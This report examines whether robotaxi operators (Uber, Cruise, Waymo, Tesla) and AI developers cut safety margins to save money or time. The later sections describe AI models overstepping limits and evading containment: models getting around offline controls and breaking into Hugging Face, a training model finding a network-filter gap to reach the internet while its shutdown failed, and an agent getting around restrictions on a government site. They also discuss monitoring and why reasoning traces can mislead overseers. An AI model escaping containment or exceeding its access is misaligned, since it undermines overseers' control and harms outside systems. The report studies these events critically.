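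Plane crashes are among the most visible and traceable accidents, yet investors penalize airlines for them less than one might expect. Rose's survey describes a study of fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, which found that an airline's shares fell by about 1.3 percent on the first trading day after a crash with passengers aboard, an average loss of $12 million in 1990 dollars. Insurers paid most of the direct costs. Before deregulation, crashes had almost no effect on ticket sales. Afterwards, the estimated loss of revenue averaged more than $100 million per crash, perhaps because passengers had more airlines to choose from. That estimate is very imprecise and based on only 13 accidents, but it suggests that competition may have made crashes more expensive for the airlines that had them.

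An accident can also ruin a company. After a ValuJet plane crashed near Miami in 1996, investigators found serious maintenance problems, and the fast-growing airline had to stop flying. In nuclear power, Vicki Bier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that a single serious accident would be disastrous for the whole industry, which gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

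Independent inspection matters most where these penalties are weak, because it does not depend on an accident happening first. A regulator that could make the $200 million company spend $2.3 million would bring the chance of an accident back to 0.1 percent. Shavell pointed out that this depends on how well the regulator knows what to require, and that compulsory insurance, another remedy, can make companies less careful if the insurer cannot observe what they do. Rules can help, as they did with small commuter airlines. The US aviation regulator tightened its requirements for their pilots, training and maintenance in the late 1970s, and deaths per passenger fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused fewer accidents.

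## Have robotaxi operators and AI developers cut safety margins to save money?

Uber made the clearest cut to safety margins in 2017, when it removed the second person from its self-driving test cars so that it could run more of them. One of those cars killed a pedestrian about five months later. It is hard to judge whether later savings at Waymo and Tesla made their cars less safe, because neither company publishes the figures needed to tell. AI developers have mostly faced pressure to release models sooner. OpenAI has twice paused work on its most advanced models, at considerable expense, after models got out of their test environments.

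### How to tell a cut from an improvement

A safety margin is protection beyond what normal operation needs, such as a spare sensor or a second pair of eyes. A company that drops one may be taking a risk, or it may have found that the protection did very little, as seems to have happened with airlines' engine checks after deregulation. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- Did the company measure what the old margin was doing before it removed it?
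- Do accident or error data since then support the change?
- Who approved it, and could that person have refused without missing a target of their own?
- Can the company put the margin back quickly?

Showing that a safeguard is unnecessary takes time. Suppose a company wants to show that serious crashes would stay below one per million miles without the safeguard. By the rule of three, its cars need to drive 3 million miles without the safeguard and without a serious crash for the company to be 95 percent confident. A fleet of 4,000 cars that drives 5 million miles a week would cover that in about four days, but every rider would share the risk. If the company removed the safeguard from only 40 cars, the test would take 60 weeks. A company in a hurry doesn't want to start with a few cars and wait, as a careful company would.

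### Uber's second operator

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other noted anything odd on a laptop. According to the NTSB's crash report, Uber merged the two jobs after fitting a tablet that made the note-taking simpler. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. With one person per car, the same staff can run twice as many.

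An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict her path. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

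Uber had weakened other protections too. The Volvo's own automatic braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during self-driving tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. During those same months, Uber made one person the main backup for the software.

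Uber said it removed the second person from each test car because the tablet made the work manageable for one. That reason does not address how often the second person had noticed a hazard that the first one missed. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also its safety manager, so the person who ran the test cars was responsible for objecting to how they ran. The change was easy to reverse. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two people, a camera that alerted supervisors if the driver looked away, and Volvo's braking switched on.

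The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. Nobody can know whether a second operator, who also had notes to take, would have shouted in time. Uber was free to decide how to staff the car, since Arizona did not require anyone in it. Uber stopped testing the day after the crash, a week before the governor suspended its permission.

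### Cruise after its crash

Cruise's case looks more like an ordinary edge case than a cut safety margin. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software wrongly concluded that something had struck the car's side. It tried to pull over, which is normally a safety feature after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

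In their first meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. They tried to play the full video, but Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, later reported that poor internet connections had kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in the other states too.

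Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case and $112,500 to the CPUC, about $2.1 million in all. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company since 2016, so fines of that size would hardly have changed anyone's behaviour. Losing the permits mattered far more. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and said it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cost pressure closed Cruise, but there is less evidence that it caused the crash. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. They may be right, but the report does not connect the pull-over fault to any test that Cruise skipped.

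### Waymo's overseas staff and smaller sensor set

Waymo saves money by basing about half of its remote agents in the Philippines and by putting 42 percent fewer sensors on its new vehicle, the Ojai, than on the Jaguar.

At the wages assumed earlier, $30 an hour in the United States and $10 in the Philippines, filling 35 seats abroad around the clock saves about $6 million a year, or 29 cents a ride. Besides the added delay and the agents' lack of American driving licences, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that foreign law, rather than American rules, may govern how the overseas offices protect data. One advantage is that agents in Manila can cover American nights while wide awake, since 3 a.m. in San Francisco is early evening there.

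Comparing how often agents at each site give wrong answers would settle this, but Waymo has not published those rates. One of its cars passed a school bus on an agent's bad advice, but a single error can't show which group makes more of them. No federal standard covers this work, so the company needed no outside approval to use agents abroad. It could reverse that decision by hiring in the United States.

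The sensor change is harder to reverse, since adding hardware to thousands of finished cars means a workshop visit for each. The Jaguar has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, while Waymo's new design has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo said in August 2024 that the newer sensors cost less without compromising safety. That is plausible, because one sharp camera can replace two poor ones, and the car's lidars and radars still work when glare blinds its cameras.

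Waymo's crash record can't yet confirm this because the comparison with human drivers ends in June 2026, a month before the Ojai carried its first paying passengers. Publishing separate crash rates for each vehicle model would answer the question within a year or so. California regulators had to approve the Ojai before it carried passengers there, so it had more outside review than Uber's decision did.

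### Tesla's monitors and cameras

Tesla began its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started running a few cars without one. Every robotaxi company eventually has to remove these monitors, because a paid monitor costs about as much as a driver. Tesla's decision should be judged by how much it knew about the cars' safety at the time.

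Waymo set a useful precedent for measuring the benefit of a safety margin in October 2020, when it published data on 6.1 million miles driven with trained staff behind the wheel. Whenever one of them had taken over, engineers simulated what the car would have done alone. The data, which also covered 65,000 driverless miles, showed 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of them only in simulation. The safety drivers had therefore prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles, nearly all of them minor by Waymo's account.

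Tesla has released no comparable count for its monitors. By July 2026 it was citing 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", without defining "notable". On Waymo's figures, human drivers in Austin have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so they would average 1.2 over 380,000 miles and would have none 29 percent of the time by chance alone. Human drivers would average more than 30 injury crashes over the 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December, so if all of those miles were unsupervised, Tesla may now have enough data for a proper comparison.

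Elon Musk told investors in October 2025 that Tesla aimed to be paranoid about deployment because a single accident would make headlines around the world. Removing monitors from a few cars at a time is consistent with that caution and easy to undo. But Tesla might also move slowly if its software still needed work, so we can't tell from the pace which explanation is right.

Relying on cameras alone is a bigger bet and much harder to reverse, because the Cybercab's hardware and software are designed around it. Tesla removed radar from its mass-market American cars in 2021, and *The Washington Post* reported two years later that Musk had overruled engineers who objected. He argues that when sensors disagree, it is unclear which one the car should rely on. The Tempe crash slightly supports this, since Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras and detected the pedestrian in time, but hit her because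 its software handled the detections badly.

How much a second kind of sensor helps depends on how often the same conditions make both fail. Suppose cameras miss one obstacle in 100,000 and lidar misses one in 10,000. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss only one obstacle in a billion. Now suppose one camera miss in ten comes from something that also defeats lidar, such as heavy snow. Both then miss about one obstacle in a million. Adding lidar makes a miss ten times rarer, compared with 10,000 times if the misses were unrelated. That is still a large gain for a part that Chinese suppliers now sell for a few hundred dollars or less.

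Most outcome data on cameras come from Tesla's customers. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The crashes are a reason for concern about Tesla's robotaxis, but they don't measure the robotaxis' safety, because the cars that crashed had human drivers who were supposed to be supervising and the robotaxis run newer software.

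### A pause that went further than the order

Waymo's freeway pause in November 2026 is the best evidence against the claim that operators cut safety margins to save money. Potter lists five areas where Waymo sold freeway rides, and California's order applied to two of them. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) quotes spokesperson Dana Gallagher as saying that Waymo had voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

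But Waymo did not act entirely voluntarily. Much the same software ran in every car, and the company would have struggled to defend a crash in Phoenix a week after California had called its freeway driving an imminent hazard. It had also kept selling freeway rides through October, when its cars were already entering closed lanes again.

### Days instead of months

AI developers can cut a different margin, the time that staff and outside experts get to look for dangerous behaviour before a release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its upcoming model o3. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date.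 OpenAI replied that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners, and in 2025 it said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

A shorter test can be as good as a long one if software now does in a day what people used to do in a month. But automated tests mostly cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that staff using a model built to work alone for very long periods had seen unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured. With the limited internal release serving as a safety margin, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

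### What the safety frameworks allow

Many leading AI developers have published frameworks that say which protections a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these frameworks share. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior leaders, who are also responsible for the release schedule, can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

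The 2025 revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had added a similar clause to its policy in 2024. The reasoning is that once a rival has released an equally dangerous system, a company that holds back does little to protect the public and loses customers to the less careful company.

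A promise to be "more protective than the rival" sets no minimum level of protection. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 100 on an invented scale and a rival released a comparable model at 60, OpenAI could drop to 61 and still keep its promise. If the rival had a similar clause and responded by dropping to 50, OpenAI could go to 51. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025), though he was glad to see the framework updated. Other critics objected that the framework no longer covered AI's power to persuade people. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might be moving that risk into its ordinary usage rules for its models.

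In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had just forced OpenAI to pause. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

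Companies now have somewhat less freedom to rewrite these documents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They can still weaken it, but they must publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both that law and the EU's AI Act.

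### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them offline during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The company also widened its monitoring, which now uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored, so a fixed computing budget covers about a sixth less of that work.

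Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. The company had never fully put this safeguard in place, so the gap did not result from a cut.

Within weeks, the new controls failed to stop a training run on time. On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff were supposed to pause the run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, so the stop came about two hours late.

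OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Its safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new training run. Full safety cases are still some way off, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, calls them "an aspirational north star".

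Training resumed without internet access, and OpenAI described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so the system doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. OpenAI's monitoring is also set up to stop a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

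Some monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes down, but research cited by Fortune (2026) shows that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

No regulator had ordered either pause, but OpenAI was under political pressure. Lawmakers were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in early August, and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face breach by September, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The two pauses lasted 25 days in all, and neither stopped all of the company's work. Still, 25 days is a real sacrifice when competitors keep working, and a company that cared only about its schedule would have fixed the filter and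 carried on.

### To save money, or to be first?

Suppose eight weeks of outside testing costs $5 million, and the finished model will bring in $50 million a week. A company trying to save money would look for ways to cut the $5 million, while one trying to be first would spend $10 million to finish in one week, because waiting eight weeks puts off $400 million of sales. Both might end up with worse testing, but making the tests cheaper would help only the company trying to save money.

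The decisions in this section differ a good deal on this:

| Decision | Money saved | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: one operator instead of two | One wage per test car | Twice the test cars for the same staff |
| Waymo: agents in the Philippines | About $6 million a year at assumed wages | Little |
| Waymo: 17 fewer sensors | Unpublished | Some, if cheaper cars allow a larger fleet |
| Tesla: no monitor in the car | One wage per car | The fleet can grow without hiring monitors |
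| OpenAI: shorter tests | Little | Weeks or months |

Waymo's overseas staffing is the only case that is mainly about money, and it saves little. The reports from OpenAI's testers and the clauses about rivals all concern speed. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so a rule that binds every developer would do more than a subsidy for testing. Developers could also agree to slow down together, but that has legal risks. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, and that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

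Outsiders see mostly what the companies choose to show them. OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, but if staff disagree, its Safety Advisory Group decides. The research groups METR and Redwood Research did write independent reports on the July breach, but no outsider has a list of the tests that a developer considered and skipped, or of the near misses that a robotaxi company's staff prevented. Disclosure can also take months. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government Medicare statistics site in June 2026, and the Australian authorities did not hear of it until September.
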